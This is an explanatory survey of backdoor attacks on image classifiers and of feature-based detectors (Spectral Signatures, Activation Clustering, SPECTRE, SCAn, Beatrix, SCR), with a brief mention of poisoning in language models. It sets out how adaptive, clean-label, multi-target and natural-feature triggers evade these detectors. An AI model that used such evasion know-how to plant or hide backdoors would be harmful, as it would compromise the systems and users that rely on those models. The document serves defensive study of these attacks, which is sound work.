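# When backdoor detection fails: the attacks that defeat feature-based and localisation-based defences, and how to characterise them

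## Backdoor attacks and the defences that search for them

A backdoor attack alters a machine-learning model so that it works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen when an input contains a particular pattern. The hidden behaviour is the backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is the trigger. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by altering some of the model's training examples. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in deep neural networks in 2017. Most research since then has dealt with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, but researchers have also put backdoors into speech, text and malware-detection systems.

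Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor, because ordinary test inputs do not contain the trigger. Defenders have therefore built methods that search for the traces a backdoor leaves in the training data or inside the model. These methods catch some attacks almost completely but miss nearly all of others. Determining which attacks they miss requires some terminology and a fairly strict definition of a failed search.

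### A yellow square on a stop sign

Suppose a company is training a classifier for road signs. An attacker takes some of the training pictures of stop signs, adds a small yellow square to each, and changes their labels to "speed limit". The model learns from the unaltered pictures to recognise stop signs, and from the altered ones to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign.

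Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, ran this attack on a set of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. Their backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. But a user would need a model without the backdoor for comparison to notice these changes, and the user Gu and colleagues had in mind has none and checks only whether accuracy on a held-out set of clean images reaches an agreed figure.

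In the network's last convolutional layer, Gu and colleagues then found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was in the picture. Many later defences rest on this kind of observation. A model turns each input into a vector of internal activations, called its features or latent representation. If the trigger produces a distinctive pattern in these features, a defender can look for that pattern without knowing the trigger. The layer where the pattern appears can vary between networks. In a simpler network for handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded to the trigger, but they found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks.

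BadNets has become the standard example, and it is still among the attacks that defence papers test most often.

### Terms and measures

A poisoned sample is a training example whose input, label or both have been altered by the attacker. The target class is the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive, here "speed limit". BadNets is a dirty-label attack, meaning that it adds a trigger to the inputs and relabels them. Other attacks leave the correct labels in place or change only the labels. An attack can also have more than one target class. In one version of the digit experiment, the trigger made the model classify every digit as the next one up.

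The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has poisoned. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define one rate for the whole training set and another for each class, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports. The two can differ by a factor of ten. For example, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, added 250 poisoned images to one class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with ten classes of 5,000 training images each. They reported the rate for that class, 5%, which is about 0.5% of the whole training set.

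Class size also limits how much of a dataset some attacks can poison. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) ran into this limit in *SoK*, a review of 183 defence papers that includes its own experiments, when they used an attack that keeps labels correct and so can poison only images already in the target class. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so poisoning every image in one class poisons only 1% of the dataset.

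Two figures describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the backdoor works. Guo and colleagues compute the success rate only on inputs from outside the target class, but *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula without this exclusion. The difference matters when success rates are low. With ten classes of equal size, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 10% under the second formula, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class.

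Even with the exclusion, the right baseline can be above zero. In one setting Tran and colleagues tried, a network trained on clean data misclassified 8% of the triggered images as the target class.

Detectors are usually evaluated by their true-positive rate, the share of poisoned items they flag, and their false-positive rate, the share of clean items they flag by mistake. The items may be training samples, inputs to a deployed model, or entire models, so a 95% true-positive rate on backdoored models does not imply the same rate on poisoned samples.

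### What each side controls

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attackers by six capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model's parameters, control of the test data, control of the source code, the ability to query the model, and any limit on the attacker's control over labels. Backdoor attacks are unusual because they typically require the attacker to alter the training data and later to get the trigger into the deployed model's input.

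Backdoor attacks differ mainly in whether the attacker trains the model. Guo and colleagues call it full control when the user outsources training to a party who turns out to be the attacker. The attacker in Gu and colleagues' work has this control and can change the data, the labels and the learning settings, or even set the network's weights by hand. Under partial control, someone else trains the model and the attacker only contributes data, for instance by leaving poisoned images on the internet for others to collect. The attacker may or may not be able to choose the labels.

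Attackers also differ in what they know. Tran and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot train the model but knows its architecture and training algorithm. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the attacker can alter the dataset at will but knows nothing beyond it. Both papers study data poisoning, but the second attacker is easier to defend against.

The data and tools available to a defender depend largely on when the defender acts. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who acts before training and has a collection of image–text pairs and some publicly available pretrained models, but does not know whether any of the pairs are poisoned. The defender in *Decoy Shortcuts* controls the training process but has no samples beyond the suspect dataset.

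Other defences are applied after the model has been trained. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), the defender has the trained classifier and a small clean dataset covering every class, but not the original training set. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the defender needs no data, only the ability to feed vectors into the model's final stage and read the scores.

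Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work after training, and about a third work during it. Many of the post-training methods depend on a small clean dataset, and the defender must be sure that it is clean and that it resembles the model's training data.

### Three things to look for

A localisation-based defence tries to find where the backdoor is. "Where" can refer to three different objects.

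Some defences search for the trigger within an input, such as the patch of an image or the words of a sentence that set off the backdoor. A defender who has the model but no triggered examples can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small change that pushes clean inputs into a given class. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) does this as one step of an audit, keeping the smallest image region that still flips the model's prediction. A compact region suggests that the search has found a patch, while a large, diffuse one suggests that the real trigger is spread over the whole image.

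A defence can search for the poisoned samples in a dataset. Tran and colleagues give every training image a score computed from its features, delete the images with the highest scores, and train a new model on the rest. This requires the training set, which someone who has only downloaded a model does not have.

A defence can also search for the features or neurons that carry the backdoor, like the three groups in the traffic-sign network. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), for example, the defender has the model's weights and a small reference dataset, and tries to reconstruct the shift that the unknown trigger would produce in the features so that they can cancel it.

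Finding one of these objects does not reveal the others. A defender may identify every poisoned sample and still have a backdoored model, because deleting data does not change a network that has already learned from it, which is why a retraining step follows. A defender may also disable the neurons responsible for the backdoor without learning who poisoned which samples. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) accordingly treats identifying poisoned samples, synthesising triggered data and removing the backdoor as separate problems. Many methods also try to identify the target class, which is not a location in any of the three senses, but repair methods often need it before they can start.

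### Four ways to fail

Guo and colleagues offer a workable standard for success called harmless removal, which requires the attack success rate to fall close to zero and clean accuracy to stay about the same. A search can fail to meet this standard in four ways, and several often occur in the same experiment.

A detector fails most plainly when it misses the poisoned samples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method of Tran and colleagues against an attack that, unlike BadNets, leaves labels correct and shows no visible trigger in the training images. The detector was given the class to examine and 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and was set to flag 135. For most of the class pairs tested, none of the flagged images was poisoned, whereas random selection would have caught about 17.

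That result also shows the second failure, discarding too many clean samples. All 135 flagged images were clean, a false-positive rate of 19%. Usually, reducing one error increases the other. *SEEP* (2024) describes a filter for text data that, where poisoned and clean sentences are mixed together in feature space, cannot remove most of the poisoned ones without also removing clean ones.

How many clean samples a filter can acceptably remove depends on the use, but even a low removal rate can mean that most deletions are mistakes. Across 19 attack set-ups, Li and colleagues' filter removed on average 98.4% of poisoned samples and 5.4% of clean ones. If those rates held for a hypothetical training set of 50,000 images, 250 of them poisoned, the filter would delete about 246 poisoned images and nearly 2,700 clean ones, so more than nine in ten deletions would be mistakes. Every deletion from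 a dataset with no poison is a mistake, and Li and colleagues report that their filter deletes some samples from such datasets.

A defence can also identify the wrong target class, or none. The detector Neural Cleanse reconstructs a candidate trigger for each class and looks for a class whose trigger is abnormally small. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), it identified the right class when the attack had a single target, but when the attack had several, no class stood out and it declared the model clean. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), another detector, SmoothInv, recovered working triggers for classes the attacker had never targeted, so the true target did not reliably stand out.

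Arazzi and Nocera tested how reliable such a verdict is by running two different probes on 89 backdoored models, all heavily poisoned with dirty-label attacks. On the 70% of models where the probes agreed, the class they named was the true target 98.4% of the time. On the rest, the answer was widened to about two candidate classes, which included the true target only 63% of the time. An error in the named class carries over into the repair. In *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025), retraining steadily removed the backdoor when it was aimed at the attacker's real target label, but failed when it was aimed at a wrong one.

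In the fourth failure, the detector removes poisoned samples but the backdoor survives. This is easy to overlook because the detector's own score can look excellent. The number of missed samples needed to preserve a backdoor varies considerably. In one run, Tran and colleagues' filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, yet the retrained model sent only 2.0% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. However, that backdoor was weak, with a success rate of 74% before filtering.

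*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), however, found that attack success in language models depended on the absolute number of poisoned examples seen in training, regardless of their share of the data. If that holds more widely, a filter that catches 95% of a large batch of poisoned examples may still leave enough for an attack to succeed. The true-positive rate is therefore not enough to tell whether a defence has worked; the model also has to be retrained and the attack success rate measured again. When Li and colleagues did so, the attack success rate was at or below 1% in 13 of their 19 set-ups.

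The attack success rate after a defence should be read alongside clean accuracy. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, outlier filters, including the method of Tran and colleagues, often preserved clean accuracy but left the backdoor working. Some other defences reduced the success rate on CIFAR-100 of an attack that keeps labels correct, but the resulting models classified fewer than one in ten clean images correctly.

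## How feature-based detectors pick out poisoned samples

Feature-based detectors use a model's internal activations, or features, to find poisoned samples. With most of them, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the features of each training sample, and groups them by class label. The defender then scores or clusters the samples within each group, deletes the suspicious ones, and trains a new model on the rest. Some detectors score inputs to a deployed model in a similar way, and the defender blocks the flagged inputs.

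Training a network on data that may be poisoned makes the poison easier to detect. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) compared two ways of separating poisoned from clean images of handwritten digits, with 10% poison in each class. Clustering the raw pixels was 59% accurate, while clustering the features of a network trained on those same images was 99.97% accurate. Tran and colleagues also found that their filter failed on raw images. They argue that training amplifies the trigger because it is such a reliable clue to the label. The defender has to assume that the amplified signal is visible at the layer where they read the features.

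Grouping samples by label removes the large differences between classes from the comparison. A stop sign with a yellow square should stand out more among speed-limit signs than among road signs of every kind. Grouping helps only if the poisoned samples share a label and that class also contains clean samples for comparison.

Scoring relies on the poisoned samples differing from the clean ones in a shared direction in feature space. Deletion also requires the poisoned samples to be a minority, because when a statistical method splits a class in two, the only reason to suspect one part, without further information, is that it is smaller. Latent separability is the broader requirement that poisoned and clean samples of the same class form distinct groups in feature space.

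### Scoring by a single direction

Spectral Signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, is the simplest complete example. The defender supplies a network trained on the suspect data and a number ε, an upper bound on how many training samples are poisoned. The algorithm then does the following for each label:

1. Compute the features r₁, …, rₙ of the n samples with that label, and their mean r̄.
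2. Subtract r̄ from each feature vector and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
3. Find v, the top right singular vector of M. This is the direction, of length one, along which the centred features vary most.
4. Give each sample the score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², its squared projection onto v.
5. Delete the 1.5 × ε samples with the highest scores.

When it has gone through every label, the defender retrains the network from a random starting point on the remaining samples.

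The direction v can reveal the poison because the class now contains two groups with different means, and the gap between the means adds variance along the line joining them. If the gap is wide enough relative to the ordinary variation within the class, that line becomes the direction of greatest variance. Clean samples then lie near the mean along v and poisoned samples lie far from it. When Tran and colleagues added triggered pictures of planes to the bird class, the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Cruder scores worked less well; the lengths of the feature vectors, for instance, overlapped substantially between clean and poisoned images.

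In Tran and colleagues' main results, the filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 set-ups. They also tested whether natural variety within a class would hide the poison, by merging cats and dogs into a single class of pets. The filter still removed every image of a car that carried the trigger and was labelled as a pet, in all eight set-ups.

The weak point in practice is ε, which the defender has to guess. The algorithm deletes the same number of samples from every class, whether or not the class is poisoned. With ε set to 250 on CIFAR-10, it would delete 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of them would be clean. The method also depends on the poisoned samples being a minority of their class. If they outnumbered the clean samples, the mean would lie closer to the poisoned samples, and the clean ones would get the higher scores.

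### Deciding whether a class is poisoned at all

Chen and colleagues' method, Activation Clustering, appeared in the same year and needs no estimate of ε. It takes the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces them to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, and splits each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Since k-means produces two clusters even in a clean class, the method needs a second step to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tested three ways to do this.

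The check that takes the least computation is to compare the sizes of the two clusters. In a poisoned class, the smaller cluster's share of the samples roughly matched the fraction that was poisoned, while clean classes tended to split more evenly. But one clean class of digits split 30/70 and a road-sign class with 30% poison split 29/71, so cluster size alone could not have distinguished the clean class from the poisoned one. Another check is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Poisoned classes usually scored higher than clean ones, but the ranges overlapped. Two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09, and clean classes scored up to 0.11.

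The most reliable test also took the most computation. The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the samples left out. If the model mostly assigns them their given label, the cluster is probably clean. If it mostly assigns them some other label, the cluster is probably poisoned, and that other label is the class the images came from. This test does not depend on which cluster is smaller, but it requires the poisoned images to look like a class other than their label, which is not the case when an attack leaves labels correct.

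### Repairing the direction

The direction in which a class's features vary most may be unrelated to a trigger. Among pictures of birds, for example, it might reflect the background. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that the poison in real data commonly lies in directions where clean features vary little, so the direction of greatest variation misses it. The method therefore whitens the features before scoring them, which means rescaling them so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. Any direction in which the class as a whole still varies more than expected is then suspicious.

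Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean samples, but the defender has only the mixed set. In SPECTRE, Hayase and colleagues use a robust estimator, which limits how far a small share of bad samples can distort the result. The estimator needs many samples relative to the number of dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images with 4,096 features each, so SPECTRE first projects the features onto far fewer dimensions.

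In an experiment with 250 poisoned images and a periodic pattern as the trigger, the procedure removed 2 of the poisoned images without whitening. It removed 105 with whitening based on the ordinary mean and covariance, and 248 with whitening based on the robust estimates.

SPECTRE also replaces the squared projection with a score that takes several directions into account. For a whitened feature vector h, the score is

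τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1)).

Here Σ is the covariance of the whitened samples, poison included, and ‖Σ‖ is its largest eigenvalue. Without poison, Σ would be close to the identity matrix I, so Σ − I measures the excess variance in each direction. The parameter α sets how heavily the score weights directions with large excess variance. At α = 0, the score is the average squared length of the vector, and as α grows, it approaches the squared projection onto the top direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In a test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, scoring by squared length left 3, and the intermediate score left none.

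To find the target class, SPECTRE runs this procedure on every class and picks the one with the highest average score. It picked correctly for every attack in the study with a success rate above 33%. Picking one class avoids deleting samples from the others, but it also means SPECTRE identifies only one target class. The defender still has to estimate the amount of poison.

### Using the other classes as a baseline

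*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines the harder case of a trigger that works only on images from particular source classes. The model then has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, so the features of poisoned samples mingle with those of clean ones and simple clustering fails to separate them. The paper's detector, SCAn, compares variation within the suspect class to variation within other classes.

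SCAn treats each feature vector as a sum, r = μ + e, where μ is the identity shared by the class and e is variation such as pose or lighting. In face recognition, μ would represent the person and e the smile. Tang and colleagues assume that e has the same distribution in every class, so a defender can estimate its covariance from a small clean dataset. SCAn then fits two models to each class's features, one with a single identity and one with two groups that have different identities but the same distribution of e. A likelihood-ratio test measures how much better the two-group model fits, and SCAn flags a class if its score lies far above the median for all classes.

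On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, SCAn detected 95% of the classes infected by this source-specific attack while flagging only 0.15% of clean classes. A clean set equal to 0.3% of the data was enough to tell the target class from the others. But SCAn compares classes with one another, which assumes that most of them are clean. With a clean set of 1%, it began to miss infected classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. More clean data helped as long as fewer than half the classes were targets. Tang and colleagues point out that attacking more classes than that noticeably lowers the model's accuracy, which would make the attack easier to detect by other means.

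### Looking beyond the mean

SCAn models two groups as Gaussian and separates them by the difference between their means. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, argue that neither choice suits triggers that a generator network creates separately for each image. Under such an attack, the means carry less information, and about 60% of the features the paper examined failed a normality test.

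The detector Beatrix measures how activations occur together. Each channel of a convolutional layer produces a map of activations over the image. The layer's Gram matrix holds the inner product of every pair of maps, so an entry is large when two channels respond strongly in the same places. The average Gram matrix of a group of samples reflects the covariance of their activations as well as the mean, so it can differ between two groups with the same mean. Beatrix also computes Gram matrices from higher powers of the activations, which give more weight to the strongest responses.

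Beatrix uses about 30 clean images per class to compute a normal range for each entry of these matrices. It bases the ranges on medians, which a few outliers barely change. An input's score is its average deviation outside these ranges, and the defender sets the threshold so that, for example, 95% of clean inputs pass. Beatrix can therefore detect poisoned samples whose activations fall outside what is normal for the class, even if they don't share a single direction.

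In Ma and colleagues' tests on GTSRB, Beatrix identified the target classes of image-specific attacks with an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for SCAn. (The F1 score combines the share of targets found with the share of alarms that are correct.) Beatrix identifies the target class by looking for an outlier among the classes, so it can't do this when an attack targets every class. Ma and colleagues show that the statistic it uses is still higher for these targeted classes than for clean classes in other models, but a defender would need such models for comparison.

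### Where in the network to look

All these scores depend on which layer the features come from. Tran and colleagues used the second-to-last residual unit of their network because it gave the best results on average. Chen and colleagues used the last hidden layer, and on handwritten digits it gave better results alone than all layers together. But their digit network had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, so they had few layers to choose from.

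*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li, 2023) studies deeper networks, covering six attacks, two image datasets and two network designs. It computes the average feature vector of clean target-class samples at every layer, then measures the cosine similarity between this average and the features of other samples, both clean and triggered, that the model assigned to the target class.

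In the second half of the network, clean samples moved towards the average first. Triggered samples followed at a later layer, where the backdoor took effect. The gap was therefore widest at an intermediate layer, which Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer. By the last feature layer the gap could almost close, as it did for BadNets on GTSRB. A detector that reads only that layer may miss the poisoned samples, even though the gap was clear a few layers earlier.

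A defender can estimate the critical layer from clean samples alone. It is usually the layer where their similarity to the class average rises most, or one of the two layers before it. Jebreel and colleagues built a detector for deployed models that adds up the similarity over these three layers and flags inputs that fall well below the clean average. It caught 98% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 and all of them on GTSRB, with false-positive rates of 1.3% and 5.9%. Activation Clustering caught 97% on CIFAR-10 but flagged 32% of clean inputs, and it caught only 25% on GTSRB. The experiments used a different network for each dataset, so the choice of layer probably doesn't fully explain that drop. But Jebreel and colleagues also report in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)* (2024) that existing detectors improve when they use the layer selected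 this way.

### Comparing each sample with clean references

The detectors described so far compare a sample with statistics for a whole class, so a clean but unusual image can look suspicious and a poisoned image can fall within the normal spread. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector of the same name that gives every sample its own baseline.

In their threat model, the attacker contributes part of the training data, can change images and labels, and targets a single class, but does not control training. The defender controls training and has a few clean labelled images of each class, 30 by default, but does not know whether the data contain poison, how much, or what kind.

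For each training sample, SCR finds the weighted average of clean reference features with the same label that is closest to the sample's features. The weights are non-negative and add up to one. Subtracting this average from the sample's features leaves a residual, the part not captured by the average. An unusual clean image may also have a large residual, so SCR looks for a shift shared by many residuals in a class. It fits a mixture of two Gaussians to each class's residuals, one centred at zero and one at an unknown shift u, and selects classes where u is much larger than in the rest. Within those classes, it scores each sample by projecting its residual onto the direction of u and sets the threshold from the scores of the clean references.

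Yang and colleagues tested SCR on 30 attack-dataset combinations covering twelve attacks, with between 0.1% and 5% of the whole training set poisoned. They ran eight other detectors on the same data.

| Dataset | SCR: true positives | SCR: false positives | Best other detector: true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 2.0% | 86.0% (SPECTRE) |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 68.8% (SAM-Beatrix) |
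| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.2% | 87.0% (Confusion Training) |

SAM-Beatrix is a variant of Beatrix that changes how the model is trained. Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean samples during training. SPECTRE had the advantage of being given the target class and the number of poisoned samples. After SCR deleted samples and the model was retrained, the average attack success rate was below 1% on all three datasets. Unlike Spectral Signatures, SCR deleted nothing from unpoisoned data.

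Trusted references also make SCR less dependent on poisoned samples being a minority of their class. When a dirty-label attack poisons 5% of CIFAR-100, about 2,500 poisoned images join a class with 500 clean ones. SCR still found at least 99.4% of the poisoned images in each of the three attacks tested at that rate.

Even when false-positive rates are low, a class can lose many of its clean images, because the deletions are concentrated in very few classes. On CIFAR-100, 0.4% of the clean images is roughly 200. If all of these come from the attacked class, SCR deletes about two-fifths of that class's clean images. The retrained models classified 86.3% of clean test images from the target class correctly, compared with 89.9% when all the poison and nothing else was removed, and 87.0% for models trained on the original clean data.

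SCR needed both the class screening and the individual baselines. Without the screening, it flagged 47% to 63% of clean samples. With one average per class instead of a baseline for each sample, it detected only 44% of the poisoned samples on Tiny ImageNet. The tests covered only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time, and Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several target classes to future work.

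### The assumptions

The pipeline and its variants rest on six assumptions. No single detector depends on all of them to the same degree.

1. The poisoned samples share a label. Otherwise, grouping by class does not bring them together.
2. They share a direction in feature space. Spectral Signatures needs this to be the direction of greatest variance, SPECTRE needs it to stand out after whitening, and SCR needs it to appear in the residuals. Beatrix needs only activations outside the normal range.
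3. They are a minority of their class. This matters most to detectors that compute their baseline from the suspect data, and less to those that use trusted samples.
4. They are visible at the chosen layer. A trace that is clear at one layer can be faint at another.
5. Few classes are targets. SCAn, SCR and the part of Beatrix that names the target class all look for classes that differ from the rest, and SPECTRE picks only one.
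6. The reference data are clean and representative. This applies to SCAn, Beatrix, SCR and the layer-wise detector, but not to Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering or SPECTRE.

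## Why every detector must assume something about the attack

An attacker can try to violate any of these six assumptions, so a detector that made none would be preferable. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no such detector can exist, because nothing in the data alone distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. In that paper, "feature" means a property of the input, such as the presence of a hat, not the model's internal activations.

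Many detectors treat poisoned samples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics, which assumes that most of the data come from a known distribution and an attacker chooses the rest. The guarantees depend on knowing something about that distribution, for example that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so a rare pattern in an image dataset may come from an attacker or occur naturally.

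### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A model trained on these data was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The hat worked as a trigger, but a cat in a hat is a fairly plausible photograph, and its label is correct. A detector that flagged these images would have the same grounds for flagging a genuine photograph of a cat in a hat.

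An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can push a model trained on ordinary ImageNet towards the class "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers have the same effect for the deer class in CIFAR-10. By most definitions these features are backdoors, but the training set contains no poisoned samples for a detector to find.

The same difficulty arises in models that analyse computer code. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a model that looks for security flaws and relies on the function strcpy, which is reasonable evidence because it is directly associated with unsafe memory operations. The paper therefore attributes the risk to excessive reliance on a feature, whatever the feature is. It also accepts that real evidence can be hard to separate from a bias in the training data, since one feature may carry both.

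*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a formal version of the claim. In its model, clean samples come from a distribution P₀ and poisoned ones from a distribution P_b, and a detector must decide whether a training set of N samples contains poison. The two distributions must have a total variation distance of at least 1 − β, where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they never produce the same sample. The detector has the whole training set and knows P₀ exactly, which is more information than any real defender has. Even so, if β is above zero and the number of possible samples is infinite, then for every detector there is some pair of distributions on which it does no better than random guessing.

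For a finite number |X| of possible samples, a detector with an error probability of at most α needs

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √(¼(log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/2α)).

The required training set thus grows roughly with the square root of |X|. There are 256³⁰⁷² possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images, so for any ordinary values of α and β the bound has thousands of digits.

This theorem applies only to detectors that must work against every possible attack. A detector that knew P_b as well as P₀ could use a standard likelihood-ratio test, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detectors succeed against particular kinds of attack. In a related result, *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) shows that, under certain assumptions, filtering the poison out of a training set is equivalent to learning a classifier that resists the backdoor.

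### Four kinds of assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences into four families by what they assume, and each assumption suggests an attack that would violate it.

The first family of detectors, which includes Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SPECTRE, assumes latent separability. An adaptive attacker can break this assumption by designing poisoned samples whose activations mix with those of clean samples.

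Other defences assume something about the trigger, such as its shape or size. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for an abnormally small trigger. A large trigger violates this assumption, and an ordinary object like a hat can serve as one without looking suspicious.

A third approach examines how samples affect the model's behaviour. Jin, Sun and Rinard developed a method, abbreviated ISPL, which assumes that training on poisoned samples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. This is plausible when the poisoned samples are mislabelled, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit". It is less plausible for clean-label attacks, which use correctly labelled pictures, because a picture of a cat can still help a model recognise cats after the attacker has added a trigger.

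The remaining defences rely on assumptions about the clean data. If every feature the model needs appears in more samples than the attacker can poison, a defender can train separate models on different parts of the dataset and combine their predictions. Levine and Feizi used this approach to certify that no attack below a certain size can change a prediction, without finding any poisoned samples. But real datasets contain many useful features that appear in only a few examples, and a defence that ignores them loses accuracy, so in practice these certificates cover only small numbers of poisoned samples.

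### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is tied to the success of the attack. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when exactly k other training examples have that feature. The output is the margin, meaning the model's score for the example's given label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is the change in output when the training set gains one more example with it:

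s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of training examples. A feature is strong if one more training example containing it noticeably improves the model's accuracy on examples with that feature. For instance, a rare breed of dog is a strong feature and grass is a weak one.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from what a working backdoor requires that the trigger should be the strongest feature. Without poisoned samples, the model does not classify triggered inputs as the target class, so g(0) is low. With all p poisoned samples in the training set, g(p) must be high. The output must therefore rise by an average of (g(p) − g(0))/p per sample. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, and they see no reason why a detector should then flag the weaker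 one. That is a fair answer for a defender who wants to remove any strong shortcut, but it does not help one who wants to know whether somebody has tampered with the data, because a clean dataset also has a strongest feature.

To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, the defender trains many models on random subsets of the data and, for each example, fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which training samples were present. The formula's weights show how much each sample raises the output on that example. Samples that share a strong feature should raise the output on one another much more than outside samples do. Finding the best group exactly is computationally hard, so the method starts from random groups and swaps samples for as long as the total improves. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and deletes the samples that appear most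 often in the resulting groups.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on eight attack set-ups, all using CIFAR-10 and the same small network, and trained 100,000 models for each. They first checked the assumption separately from the search. Using the true list of poisoned samples, they estimated the trigger's strength at every training example and measured how well these estimates separated poisoned from clean examples. The table reports this as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance. The last four columns show accuracy on triggered test images, where high accuracy means the backdoor no longer works.

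| Set-up | Poisoning rate | AUROC of trigger strength | No defence | Spectral Signatures | ISPL | Strongest-feature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 99.9% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 2. Dirty-label | 5% | 60.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 3. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 98.0% | 49.6% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 4. Dirty-label | 5% | 97.7% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
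| 5. Clean-label | 1.5% | 99.9% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| 6. Clean-label | 5% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 7. Clean-label, non-adversarial | 5% | 97.0% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| 8. Clean-label, non-adversarial | 10% | 98.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Khaddaj and colleagues define the attacker's budget as a share of the whole training set. By that definition, the 10% rate in set-up 8 would mean poisoning every image in the target class, so the clean-label rates may be shares of that class instead.

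The assumption held in seven set-ups and failed in the second, where the AUROC was 60.9%. The attack was very effective, but the model's output had saturated. Even a random half of the training data contained so many poisoned samples that adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on random 30% subsets instead, which contain fewer poisoned samples, the AUROC rose to 99.34%. The other dirty-label attack with 5% poisoning did not saturate the output, so the poisoning rate alone does not predict saturation.

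The justification does not rule out this failure, because a successful attack guarantees only that the output rises steeply somewhere between 0 and p poisoned samples. The method measures the slope around a single point, which depends on the subset size. Khaddaj and colleagues could see that the point was wrong because they knew which samples were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes and train a new batch of models for each.

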